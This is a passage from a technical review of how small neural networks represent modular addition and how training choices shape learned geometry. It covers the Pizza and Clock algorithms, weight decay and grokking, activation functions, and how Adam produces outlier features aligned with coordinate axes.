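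A theorem in the paper states the two cases formally, and a remark adds that the circle attention produces in the Clock cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions. This follows almost immediately, because the theorem assumes simple neurons, which contain no products of a wave in *a* with a wave in *b*. The case against the Clock therefore depends on measurements of trained networks.

### What the trained networks contain

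The most direct evidence comes from the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the Pizza and the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied principal component analysis to one frequency cluster from each, and to clusters from two networks without attention, one that added the embeddings and one that concatenated them. The first two components explained more than 99% of the variance in both published transformers and in the network that added the embeddings. In the network that concatenated them, each of the first four components explained about 25%.

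In both published transformers, the neurons in the cluster also responded most strongly when a and b were close together and more weakly as the gap between them grew. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on this gap as the distinguishing feature of the Pizza algorithm. This response pattern and the near-perfect disc together imply that a typical neuron's two phases differ by less than about 12°, or two steps on a circle of 59 points, even in the network with learned attention.

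The published version of the paper extends the comparison by using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity index that is unaffected by rotations. It uses CKA to compare first-layer pre-activations with an ideal disc, an ideal torus and the circle of the Clock.

| Ideal shape | Embeddings added | Constant attention | Learned attention | Embeddings concatenated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.707 |
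| Torus | 0.706 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.994 |
| Circle of the Clock | about 0 | about 0 | 0.012 | about 0 |

An exact disc compared with an exact torus has a linear CKA of 1/√2, or 0.707, so a network that closely matches one shape should score near 0.7 against the other. Three of the architectures therefore match the disc closely, and the fourth matches the torus. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used linear CKA, the ratio of 0.012 to 0.974 for learned attention means the circle's two dimensions hold about 1% as much variance as the disc's two.

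To compare phases across many runs, the group trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks of each architecture and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. A simple neuron peaks where both of its cosines peak, so after relabelling to frequency 1, equal phases put the peak on the diagonal a = b. In networks that added the embeddings, all the peaks lay on the diagonal. With either kind of attention, most lay on or near it, and with concatenation they spread over the whole square of (a, b) pairs.

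The paper measures how far apart two such distributions are with the maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic compares the similarity of points from different samples with the similarity of points from the same sample, and is zero for identical distributions. Between constant and learned attention, the published version reports 0.024 for the peaks and 0.018 for a second estimate based on each neuron's centre of mass. A table in the preprint lists these values as 0.034 and 0.021. The difference between versions does not affect the conclusion, because the same table puts both kinds of attention between 0.17 and 0.21 from concatenation.

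For deeper networks, the researchers counted holes. A disc has one connected piece and no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and encloses a void. They used persistent homology, which joins nearby points at increasing distances and keeps the holes that survive over a wide range of distances. The experiment used 100 runs of each architecture with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, networks with added embeddings and networks with either kind of attention mostly had discs, while networks with concatenated embeddings had tori. From the second layer on, the first three architectures had discs or circles, with fewer discs under learned attention, while the concatenating networks changed directly from tori to circles.

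Persistent homology easily misses a small hole. It sometimes found a disc in the output scores, where the correct answer requires a ring, and the researchers found the ring in every such case they checked by hand. Some of the discs counted in later layers may also be rings with small holes. This is less of a concern in the first layer, where CKA and the principal components also indicate a disc.

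### Whether the two attention types use the same algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude in their abstract that constant and learned attention "implement the same algorithm". They also found differences between the two in their tests, including on the measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed. The table gives the maximum mean discrepancies from the preprint. Values can be compared within a row but not between rows, because their scale depends on the data.

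| Property compared | Constant vs learned attention | Constant attention vs added embeddings | Constant attention vs concatenated embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of each neuron's peak | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.199 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 0.753 | 1.226 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.273 | 1.350 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but that means little here. The test for the peaks drew 20,000 points from each distribution, enough to detect a trivial difference, and treated neurons from the same network as independent. The sizes of the differences are more useful. On the position of the peaks and on distance irrelevance, the two kinds of attention are much closer to each other than to either network without attention. On gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of attention are more than half as far apart as constant attention is from concatenation.

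Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that the old measures only track whether a neuron's two phases agree. Networks that add the embeddings have high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and networks that concatenate them have the opposite. Networks with learned attention cover a wide range in between. According to the paper, where they fall depends on how far their neurons' phases have moved apart and how well their frequencies complement one another. Neither measure always separates learned from constant attention. The group calculated gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100.

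The reply works well for distance irrelevance. Each circle may favour pairs with a small gap, but different frequencies are weak for different pairs, so the total score can be nearly even. It works less well for gradient symmetricity. The published learned-attention network had a value of only 33%, yet the cluster the group examined was almost a perfect disc, so its phases must nearly agree. The network's other clusters may be less regular, or the measure may respond to something the disc doesn't show. The disc describes pre-activations at the 3,481 actual pairs of embeddings, while the gradients describe what happens when an embedding moves slightly in any direction, including directions in which no number's embedding lies. With learned attention, this movement also changes the attention weights.

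Direct evidence also shows that learned attention does some multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found first-layer neurons in these networks that combined the simple form with a second-order term, a wave in a + b. This term explains why a few peaks lie off the diagonal in a pattern that constant attention does not produce. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to give every neuron in a cluster this term. This fits the transformer that Nanda and colleagues examined, in which attention supplied usable products at only two of five frequencies. The Clock's multiplication therefore occurs in attention, but the simple form accounts for most of what reaches the ReLU layer.

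The comparison between the attention types has a further weakness, because the training settings differed.

| Architecture | Learning rate | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | 0.00075 | 0.000025 |
| Constant attention | 0.00025 | 0.000001 |
| Embeddings added | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Embeddings concatenated | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

The networks with learned attention had three times the learning rate and 25 times the penalty of those with constant attention. These settings could cause any remaining difference between the two, or hide a difference that attention causes. McCracken and colleagues used equal settings in their grid search, but they tested whether neurons are simple, not whether their phases agree. None of this affects the result for the two published transformers, which Zhong and colleagues trained.

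How much the word "same" can bear depends on the level of description. The paper proposes that every architecture approximates one map from the torus to the circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

With the torus coordinates filled in, these are the cosine and sine of θ_a + θ_b. But any network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with scores that peak at the correct sum has to approximate this map. That includes both the Clock and the Pizza as Zhong and colleagues defined them, so agreement at this level can't show whether the networks use one algorithm or two.

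The description is still useful for predicting which small changes to the embeddings will cause a network to make errors. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* starts from the same map and predicts that efficient attacks target the frequencies that the network uses. Its experiments confirm this.

A stricter meaning of "same algorithm" would require the same intermediate steps. The evidence for this is good up to the input of the ReLU layer, where both kinds of attention produce a disc with similar phases. This counts against the original picture, in which learned attention produces a finished sum of angles, but it does not prove that the ReLU layer processes the two discs in the same way. Yip and colleagues traced that step through the weights of constant-attention networks. Doing the same for learned-attention networks would settle more than another comparison of shapes. In *Unifying Mechanistic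 Interpretations*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say more cautiously that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the output.

### Adding the inputs or keeping them apart

The networks that concatenate their inputs complicate the claim of universality. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include them by suggesting that all networks learn either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because a projection can merge points and close holes, and no linear map can recover the torus from the disc. The suggestion does rule out a first layer that receives the circle of the Clock, but it treats two clearly different geometries as one.

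This difference between disc and torus is also the best-controlled result in the paper. The two architectures without attention had the same learning rate, penalty, optimizer and batch size, and differed only in whether the first layer received the sum E_a + E_b or the two embeddings concatenated. Only addition forces a neuron's two phases to be equal, which fits the Clock-like distance irrelevance that Zhong and colleagues had measured in their network with concatenated embeddings.

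Both kinds of transformer behave more like networks that add the two embeddings than like networks that concatenate them. Constant attention weights the two numbers equally, and learned attention appears to stay close enough to equal weights for the sum to dominate. The residual stream carries an extra copy of the second number's embedding, which lets a neuron's two phases differ somewhat and may explain why some peaks lie off the diagonal even with constant attention. But by one measure, the distance of each neuron's centre of mass from the diagonal, both kinds of transformer are slightly further from the adding networks (0.77 and 0.75) than from the concatenating ones (0.70 and 0.64). The appendix concludes that they are "far from vector addition", although the main text calls both kinds of transformer and the adding networks nearly the same. The measure probably gives this result because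 every neuron in an adding network lies exactly on the diagonal, so even a slight spread counts as a large departure.

A concatenating network could also learn the disc by using the same weights for both embeddings. In practice it learns the torus, so the architecture permits the torus but something else must cause it. The margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues suggests one cause, since unequal phases let neurons cancel the waves that would otherwise favour wrong answers. Random initial weights may be another, because when each input has its own, nothing in the initialization ties one phase to the other. In the two-layer networks of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which had separate weights for each input, the phases were independent and uniformly distributed, both across neurons and between the two inputs.

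All four architectures learn the same table of sums, which doesn't change when a and b are swapped. A population of neurons can have this symmetry even if each neuron's two phases differ, as long as a neuron with phases of 40° and 100° is as likely as one with 100° and 40°. Adding shared embeddings before the first nonlinearity imposes the symmetry on every neuron, which makes the two phases equal and produces the disc. If the inputs stay separate, the symmetry constrains only the distribution of neurons, so a torus is possible.

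## Controlled experiments: activation function and weight decay in small networks

The activation function can also affect whether a data symmetry holds in each neuron or only across the population, even in a task with no circles.

### Tanh keeps the labels, ReLU keeps more of the inputs

In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes. They drew the cluster centres x₁ to x₄ at random from a Gaussian and scattered samples around each. The label was 0 for the first two clusters and 1 for the other two. Random centres in many dimensions are nearly equidistant, so swapping the two clusters within a class leaves the task almost unchanged.

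Some networks used ReLU and others used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers measured the hidden layer's shape by comparing it with the inputs and with the labels, using an index equivalent to linear CKA. If the centres were exactly equidistant, a layer that preserved all the distances would score 1 against the inputs and 0.58 against the labels. The scores would be reversed for a layer that kept only the labels.

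They also tested how consistently the hidden layer encoded the label. The parallelism score measures whether the step from x₁ to x₃ points in the same direction as the step from x₂ to x₄. For another measure, they trained a linear classifier on one such pair and tested it on the other.

Across 20 networks of each kind, the tanh networks matched the labels more closely and did better on both consistency measures, while the ReLU networks stayed closer to the inputs. Both kinds learned the task but differed on groupings they had not learned, such as x₁ and x₃ against x₂ and x₄. As training progressed, a linear classifier became better at recovering these groupings from the ReLU networks and worse at recovering them from the tanh networks.

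Alleman and colleagues traced the difference to the slope of the activation function. They held the output weights at ±1, so that each hidden neuron's learning depended only on its own input weights w. A training step then changes w in proportion to

Σᵢ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where f′ is the slope and εᵢ is the error on cluster i times the neuron's output weight.

Suppose a neuron that supports label 1 has a pre-activation of 2 for x₃ and −0.5 for x₄, and the errors on both clusters are equal. The slope of ReLU is 1 at 2 and 0 at −0.5, so the gradient step strengthens the response to x₃ and x₄ contributes nothing. The slope of tanh is 0.07 at 2 and 0.79 at −0.5, so the step adds about eleven times as much of x₄ as of x₃, and the two responses move closer together. Tanh neurons therefore come to respond similarly to both clusters in a class. Many ReLU neurons specialize in whichever cluster their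 random initial weights favoured, so the symmetry holds at most across the population of neurons.

Unlike ReLU, tanh levels off at both ends and is nearly linear around zero. To separate these properties, the researchers capped ReLU at 1, which made it level off at both ends but left the kink at zero. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting an ordinary ReLU to make it linear around zero moved the geometry only modestly towards the labels. Levelling off at both ends is therefore the main cause of the difference in geometry.

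The contrast also depends on the data. When clusters with the same label sat on opposite corners of a square, neither kind of network could represent the labels well in one hidden layer. With enough noise in the training inputs, tanh networks became more like ReLU networks. The difference persisted, though its size varied, in most other settings, including tasks with 32 clusters, networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers, and convolutional networks trained on photographs.

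### Modular addition and the even part of the activation function

In modular addition, the activation function can determine whether a network learns a general solution. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with several activation functions and a range of weight decays. With ReLU or squaring neurons, the networks generalized well at a suitable weight decay. Tanh networks did very poorly on unseen sums, and linear networks could hardly fit even the training sums.

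Tanh fails because it is an odd function, meaning f(−x) = −f(x). An odd function applied to a cosine wave produces only odd multiples of the wave's frequency, so tanh cannot produce the doubled frequency that the network needs. ReLU produces it through its even part, |x|/2. A bias term would give tanh an even part too, but these networks had no biases.

He et al. tested the role of ReLU's even part more directly by training a ReLU network for p = 23 and then replacing its activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and x⁸. It fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing.

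### A circle or a simplex

Neural collapse is a pattern that classifiers often approach late in training when their classes are equally common. The activations for all examples of a class converge to the class mean. The K class means form a simplex, in which any two have a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1) when measured from their common centre. The output weights line up with these means, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

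The simplex that neural collapse predicts for modular addition can be built from circles like those many networks learn. If we place the numbers 0 to 58 on all 29 frequency circles at once, each with radius 1, the inner product of a number's vector with itself is 29, and with any other number's vector it is −½. Their cosine similarity is therefore −1/58, the same as in a simplex of 59 points. The simplex and the single circle both have the cyclic symmetry of the task and differ only in how many frequencies they include.

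Some networks do approach the simplex. He and colleagues found wide networks that used every frequency, with similar weight sizes and evenly spread phases. If each frequency also has the same number of neurons, the output weights for p = 23 form a simplex in 22 dimensions. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) derives that networks with enough neurons also use every frequency when they add more than two numbers.

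Even so, the match with neural collapse is incomplete. He et al. proved that an idealized network of this kind, with neurons that square their inputs, also produces peaks at two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the correct answer. The scores therefore depend on a and b individually as well as on their sum.

Weight decay may explain why other networks learn a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* compares the two shapes for K classes, using output weight vectors of length 1. The simplex separates the classes better, but for large K its advantage in cross-entropy approaches a constant, about 0.24 at the scale used in the paper's example. Weight decay penalizes the circle less. If the output matrix is a product of two trained matrices, penalizing their squared weights amounts to penalizing the sum of the product's singular values. For K = 97, this sum is 13.9 for the circle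 and 96.5 for the simplex.

The circle has the lower total loss once the weight-decay coefficient exceeds about 0.236/82.6, or 0.0029. This threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/K, because the circle's reduction in the weight penalty grows with the number of classes, K, while its disadvantage in unregularized loss does not.

The calculation fixes the scale of the scores, which favours the circle. At the example's scale, neither shape gives confident predictions. The cross-entropy is 3.8 for the circle and 3.6 for the simplex, compared with 4.6 for guessing. To reduce it to 0.01, a network would have to multiply the scores by about 2,500 with one circle but only about 9 with a simplex. Larger scores require larger weights, so weight decay does not favour a single circle as clearly as the threshold suggests.

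Several circles are a compromise, since they separate neighbouring answers far better than one circle and still need few dimensions. For example, the recurrent network in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) needed 12 components of its embedding matrix to keep full accuracy at modular addition, which is enough for six circles because each circle takes two dimensions.

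### Which layer organizes first

*Beyond Neural Collapse* also explains why the output weights often become organized before the embeddings. The gradient that reaches the last hidden layer is a combination of the output weight vectors. Once those vectors lie in a plane, this gradient can move the embeddings only within a corresponding plane, and weight decay shrinks any component outside that plane.

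Within the plane, the loss is lowest when the sum of each pair of embeddings points in the same direction as the output vector for its answer. If all the embeddings also have the same length, they are evenly spaced around a circle.

In this theory, weight decay thus penalizes the circle less than other arrangements and removes the parts of the embeddings that the circle doesn't use. However, the derivation assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane and that the network adds the embeddings. It therefore explains how a circle could spread from the output to the embeddings better than it explains how the output weights first settle into a plane.

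### What happens when weight decay changes

Networks trained on part of the addition table often fit the training sums long before they get unseen sums right, a delay called grokking. Wang and colleagues varied weight decay in this setting and gave 10% of the training sums random labels. They trained the networks with Adam and applied weight decay as a penalty added to the loss.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training sums | Randomly labelled training sums | Unseen sums |
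|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorized | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorized | almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | mostly correct |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | not learned |

Without weight decay, the network memorized the training data and did not generalize. Too much decay pushed all the weights to zero. How much decay is too little or too much depends on the optimizer, and AdamW needed roughly 1,000 times as much for similar results.

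Wang and colleagues explain the pattern as a survival threshold for neurons. For small weights, each frequency in a neuron evolves almost independently of the others. If its three amplitudes (one for each input and one for the output) all equal x and its phases match, then approximately

dx/dt = Cx² − λx,

where λ is the weight decay and C depends on the data. The amplitude grows only if it starts above λ/C, so doubling the decay doubles the amplitude a frequency needs to survive. In the trained networks, most neurons shrank to almost nothing, while the few that grew had nearly all their strength at one frequency. The correctly labelled sums supplied almost all of the force behind this growth.

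In a test with 50 neurons, the approximation correctly predicted the final frequency of 93% of those that survived.

He and colleagues followed one such training run, with p = 23 and a weight decay of 2. While the network memorized the training sums, all the frequencies in each neuron grew. Next, the strongest frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and the test loss fell sharply. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay dominated, and accuracy on unseen sums slowly approached 100%. This pruning removes weak frequencies within each neuron, so it does not show whether weight decay also removes companion circles. The run also used only one value of weight decay, so it cannot show how the number of frequencies depends on that value.

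Neurons can settle on a single frequency without weight decay. The lottery that He and colleagues describe leads to this when training starts from small weights and uses the full table. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, need not settle on one frequency.

### Bounding the norms instead of shrinking the weights

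If weight decay helps by keeping the network from growing large, a direct limit on size might replace it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested this with one-layer transformers for p = 113, trained on 30% of the table with AdamW. The standard networks used layer normalization, which rescales activations but lets the network learn their scale. The bounded networks instead scaled every residual-stream vector and output weight vector to length 1, and computed each score as 10 times a cosine similarity.

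The table gives the average number of passes through the training data before the networks generalized, over ten runs.

| Network | Weight decay | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Bounded | 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Bounded | 0 | 2,480 | 820 |

At the lower learning rate, bounding the residual stream made generalization about 22 times faster, with or without weight decay. At the higher rate, generalization was 5 times faster with decay and almost 10 times faster without. In the bounded networks, accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together, without the usual delay. Scaling only the output weights did not remove the delay, so the limit on the residual stream matters.

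This effect is mostly on speed. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the scores, successful networks of every kind still answered over 99% of the sums correctly. A transformer can therefore rely on a few frequencies without weight decay. Other frequencies may still have been present, since this test shows only that the correct answer can score highest without them.

Weight decay did affect the activations of the bounded networks. Waves in a + b at a single frequency explained up to 63% of the variance in their ReLU layer without weight decay, but at most 29% with it. The figure for the standard network was 54%. Yildirim argues that weight decay makes training less stable because, when a network rescales its activations, shrinking the weights hardly changes the output but makes each training step change their direction more.

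Yildirim also fixed the attention weights at one third for each of the three tokens (a, b and the equals sign). All ten networks with layer normalization then reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums, again without the usual delay. But these runs also used a different averaging constant in AdamW (0.98 instead of 0.999), so the experiment does not isolate the effect of attention on speed.

Yildirim suggests that the bounded network favours the Clock, and that the delay results from freedom that allows solutions like the Pizza. The frequency measurements cannot test this interpretation, because both algorithms produce waves in a + b. The runs with fixed attention are evidence against it, because those networks generalized without the products that the Clock obtains from attention.

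Whether bounding speeds up learning depends on the task. Yildirim repeated the experiment with a task in which the network combines two reorderings of five objects, and the result depends on their order. Eight of ten networks with layer normalization generalized. All twenty bounded networks learned the training examples perfectly, but none generalized. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) studies how a less drastic change, the position of layer normalization, affects the speed of grokking.

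### When non-negative neurons favour the axes

Weight decay alone doesn't favor any rotation of the features, but it can help align features with single neurons when activations cannot be negative. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) studied this combination to explain why many brain cells respond to only one variable. It proved that if neurons with non-negative activations encode independent variables linearly, with a fixed total variance, the average squared activation is lowest when each neuron encodes at most one variable.

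Suppose two independent variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that carries one of them must add a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, so its average squared activation is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. A neuron that carries their sum divided by √2 can receive values as low as −√2, so it must add √2, and its average squared activation is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3. Aligning the neurons with the variables therefore gives a lower average squared activation.

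Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks on inputs that were mixtures of six independent variables. With non-negative activations and penalties on both activity and weights, each hidden neuron specialized in one variable. Removing any one of these conditions produced neurons that mixed variables. The weight penalty matters because a network could otherwise shrink its activations and compensate with larger output weights. Deep ReLU networks also separated the variables, but when the inputs were nonlinear mixtures, they did so only in their later layers.

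The theory doesn't carry over fully to ReLU networks. In a correction, Whittington and colleagues restricted their second theorem to linear codes and gave a counterexample in which four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of two diagonal combinations of the variables. Every neuron mixes both variables, yet the neurons need no added constants and their activity is half that of the best linear code with equally large output weights. Rotating the two combinations doesn't change the total activity, because the squares of the positive and negative parts add up to the square of the whole. The evidence that ReLU networks separate variables for the reason the theory gives is therefore experimental.

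Alignment also depends on the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) derives exact conditions for it in linear autoencoders, networks that reconstruct their own input. These conditions depend on the range of values that the variables can take together, rather than on whether they are statistically independent. In the example with two variables, the mixed neuron incurs a larger penalty because both variables can reach −1 at once. If the points filled a disc instead of a square, the values along any direction would go no lower than −1, and a mixed neuron would incur no more penalty than an aligned one.

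A circular embedding has almost the same range in every direction, so for a linear code these penalties hardly depend on a neuron's phase. This is consistent with the uniformly spread phases that He et al. found.

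## Controlled experiments: how Adam ties features to coordinate axes

In large trained language models, a few coordinates of the transformer's residual stream reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. This is unexpected because one can rotate the stream without changing the network's function, so no coordinate should matter more than any other direction. Non-negative activations can tie features to single neurons, but that doesn't explain these outliers, since the stream's coordinates can take either sign. Elhage and colleagues investigated why the outliers lie along the axes.

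### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Sampling an independent Gaussian number for each coordinate and rescaling the resulting vector gives a random direction. If every feature has a random direction, each therefore contributes roughly Gaussian coordinates to an activation vector. A sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, so the activation vector's coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. An average kurtosis clearly above 3 over many tokens (the words and word fragments that the model processes) shows that features favour the axes.

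Elhage and colleagues trained a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

They first suspected layer normalization, the one step in the network that treats the stream's coordinates separately. It subtracts the mean over all coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. They replaced it with a version that does not subtract the mean and uses a single scale for the whole vector. The tails stayed as heavy or became slightly heavier.

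Rounding error was another possible explanation. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated all the weight matrices of a trained model, the loss changed far less than it varies between runs with different random initial weights.

To also test rounding during training, they inserted fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. In one model, all layers used the same rotation. Every layer undoes this rotation before it computes anything, so apart from rounding, this is the original training run in different coordinates. The kurtosis of the stream fell to 3, but undoing the rotation restored the vectors' heavy tails. The outliers therefore followed the axes in which the program stores the weights, whereas rounding errors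 in the stream would have produced outliers in the stream's own coordinates.

In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared axes. The stream again had a kurtosis of 3, and the vectors entering the layers had only slightly heavy tails. This suggests that large outliers arise when many layers share axes. Both rotated models predicted text as well as the original, so a transformer does not need outliers to perform well.

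Adam was the most likely remaining cause, because it scales the step for each stored weight separately. But Elhage and colleagues did not train a model with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

### Replacing Adam, then rotating it

A later experiment made the missing comparison by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories with each optimizer. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on random batches of data. The SGD run used momentum and needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

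This shows that the choice of optimizer matters, but not that the axes are the reason, because SGD also lacks Adam's separate step size for each coordinate and trained for much longer. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, therefore kept the separate step sizes and changed the axes. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the new coordinates and rotates the step back.

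In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 for the first token and from 352 to 3.0 for all others. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed, going from 13.4 to 13.3. However, this model also had a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights.

The ordinary softmax produces weights that add up to 1, so an attention head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. The first token often receives this surplus attention, because it is the only one available at every position. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator, which gives

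exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)).

All the weights can now be close to zero. The researchers tested this change and the rotated optimizer separately in models with 130 million parameters. The table gives the average kurtosis over all layers.

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Modified softmax | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
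| Rotated Adam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In the Llama 2 architecture, rotating Adam had a large effect with the modified softmax and no effect without it, so the two causes interact. In GPT-2, the modified softmax mainly affected the first token and the rotated optimizer mainly affected the others. Kaul and colleagues took this GPT-2 result as evidence of two unrelated phenomena.

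The softmax cannot favour an axis, because it depends only on inner products between vectors, which do not change when one rotates the stream and adjusts the maps to match. If nothing else in training depended on the axes, the kurtosis would be about 3 with either softmax. Some other part of training must therefore have still depended on the axes after Adam was rotated, and the extreme activations of the first token may have amplified the effect. The rotation may also have been incomplete. A full rotation of a weight matrix with a million entries takes a trillion numbers to specify, so large models have to use restricted rotations.

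In shorter training runs, Kaul and colleagues also varied the normalization layer and the optimizer. With the modified softmax and a single normalization scale, kurtosis was 140 under Adam, 70 under RMSProp (which resembles Adam without the running average of the gradient), 5.0 under SGD with momentum, and 3.0 under rotated Adam. The SGD model trained eight times as long and ended with a lower perplexity than the Adam model (25.3 versus 26.6), so its low kurtosis was not due to poor learning.

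Rotated Adam no longer prevented outliers when the researchers restored the ordinary softmax (kurtosis 323) or standard layer normalization (188). This refines the earlier result on normalization. The separate scales can produce outliers even when Adam does not favour the axes, but removing them does not prevent outliers if Adam already favours the axes.

### How normalization and learning rate affect outliers

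*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) examined which other choices make outliers larger. It used a different kurtosis, computed from the root mean square s_j of each coordinate j over all inputs. This kurtosis is the mean of s_j⁴ over coordinates, divided by the square of the mean of s_j². It ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to the number of coordinates, when only one is active. Randomly oriented features give a value between 1 and about 3, depending on how similar the inputs' activation vectors are.

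Let X contain the activations of n inputs, one row per input and one column for each of d coordinates, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. Then

n²d · kurtosis + (sum of squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = sum of squared entries of XXᵀ.

The right-hand side is large when a layer gives different inputs similar vectors. The left-hand side must then be large too, but either outliers or correlations between coordinates can make it large.

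Suppose a layer represents two inputs by the same vector, either (√2, 0) or (1, 1). The right-hand side is 16 in both cases. With (√2, 0), the kurtosis is 2 and the kurtosis term contributes all 16. With (1, 1), the kurtosis is 1, and the kurtosis term and the correlation between the coordinates contribute 8 each. A 45° rotation turns one arrangement into the other. If the layer instead represented the two inputs by perpendicular vectors of the same length, the right-hand side would be 8 and the kurtosis would have to be 1.

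Similar activation vectors therefore make outliers possible, and their orientation determines whether outliers occur. In an Adam-trained model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the largest outliers also had the most similar activation vectors, and outlier size and vector similarity peaked at about the same time in training.

The experiment that best separates orientation from step size used SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system derived from past gradients. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) argues that per-coordinate scaling concentrates activity in single coordinates, while SOAP spreads it over several. The paper also proves that, apart from very small terms, the main contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger under SOAP than under a per-coordinate optimizer.

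He, Noci and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and changed the settings one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it, except that the SOAP row uses the original value of ε, the constant in Adam's denominator.

| Setting | Kurtosis with layer normalization | Kurtosis without standard normalization layers |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, initial settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
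| No dropout (random deactivation of neurons) | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 1.2 |

SOAP is most fairly compared with the higher-learning-rate row, which has the same ε. Changing the axes reduced the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 with layer normalization and from 12.0 to 1.2 without it. SOAP also predicted text slightly better, so the model did not avoid outliers by learning less. In a third architecture, which adds a gate to attention, the kurtosis fell less, from 28.8 to 16.7.

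Raising ε makes Adam's steps depend less on each weight's gradient history, so the lower kurtosis in that row also points to per-coordinate scaling as the cause. The learning rate determines how far this scaling can move the weights at each step.

Removing the normalization layers reduced the outliers much more than simplifying their scales did. To keep training stable, He, Noci and colleagues reduced each layer's contribution to the stream and normalized the queries and keys inside attention instead. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, this kept the kurtosis below 10, while the standard design exceeded 600 at the same loss. Architecture therefore strongly affects outlier size even with the same optimizer.

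### Rotations that leave the loss unchanged

These experiments measure the orientation of activations. Singh asked whether an optimizer's dependence on axes can also change the function that a network learns.

Suppose a model uses two matrices U and V only through their product UVᵀ. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ,

so rotating both matrices changes neither the predictions nor the loss. An optimizer respects this symmetry if a run that starts from (UQ, VQ) stays equal to the original run multiplied by Q at every step. The products then remain identical throughout training.

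Singh shows that an optimizer using only the current gradient G respects all these rotations if and only if its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix-valued function. Rotation turns G into GQ, but GQ(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, so H(GGᵀ) stays the same and the update is multiplied by Q. A fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately does not have this form.

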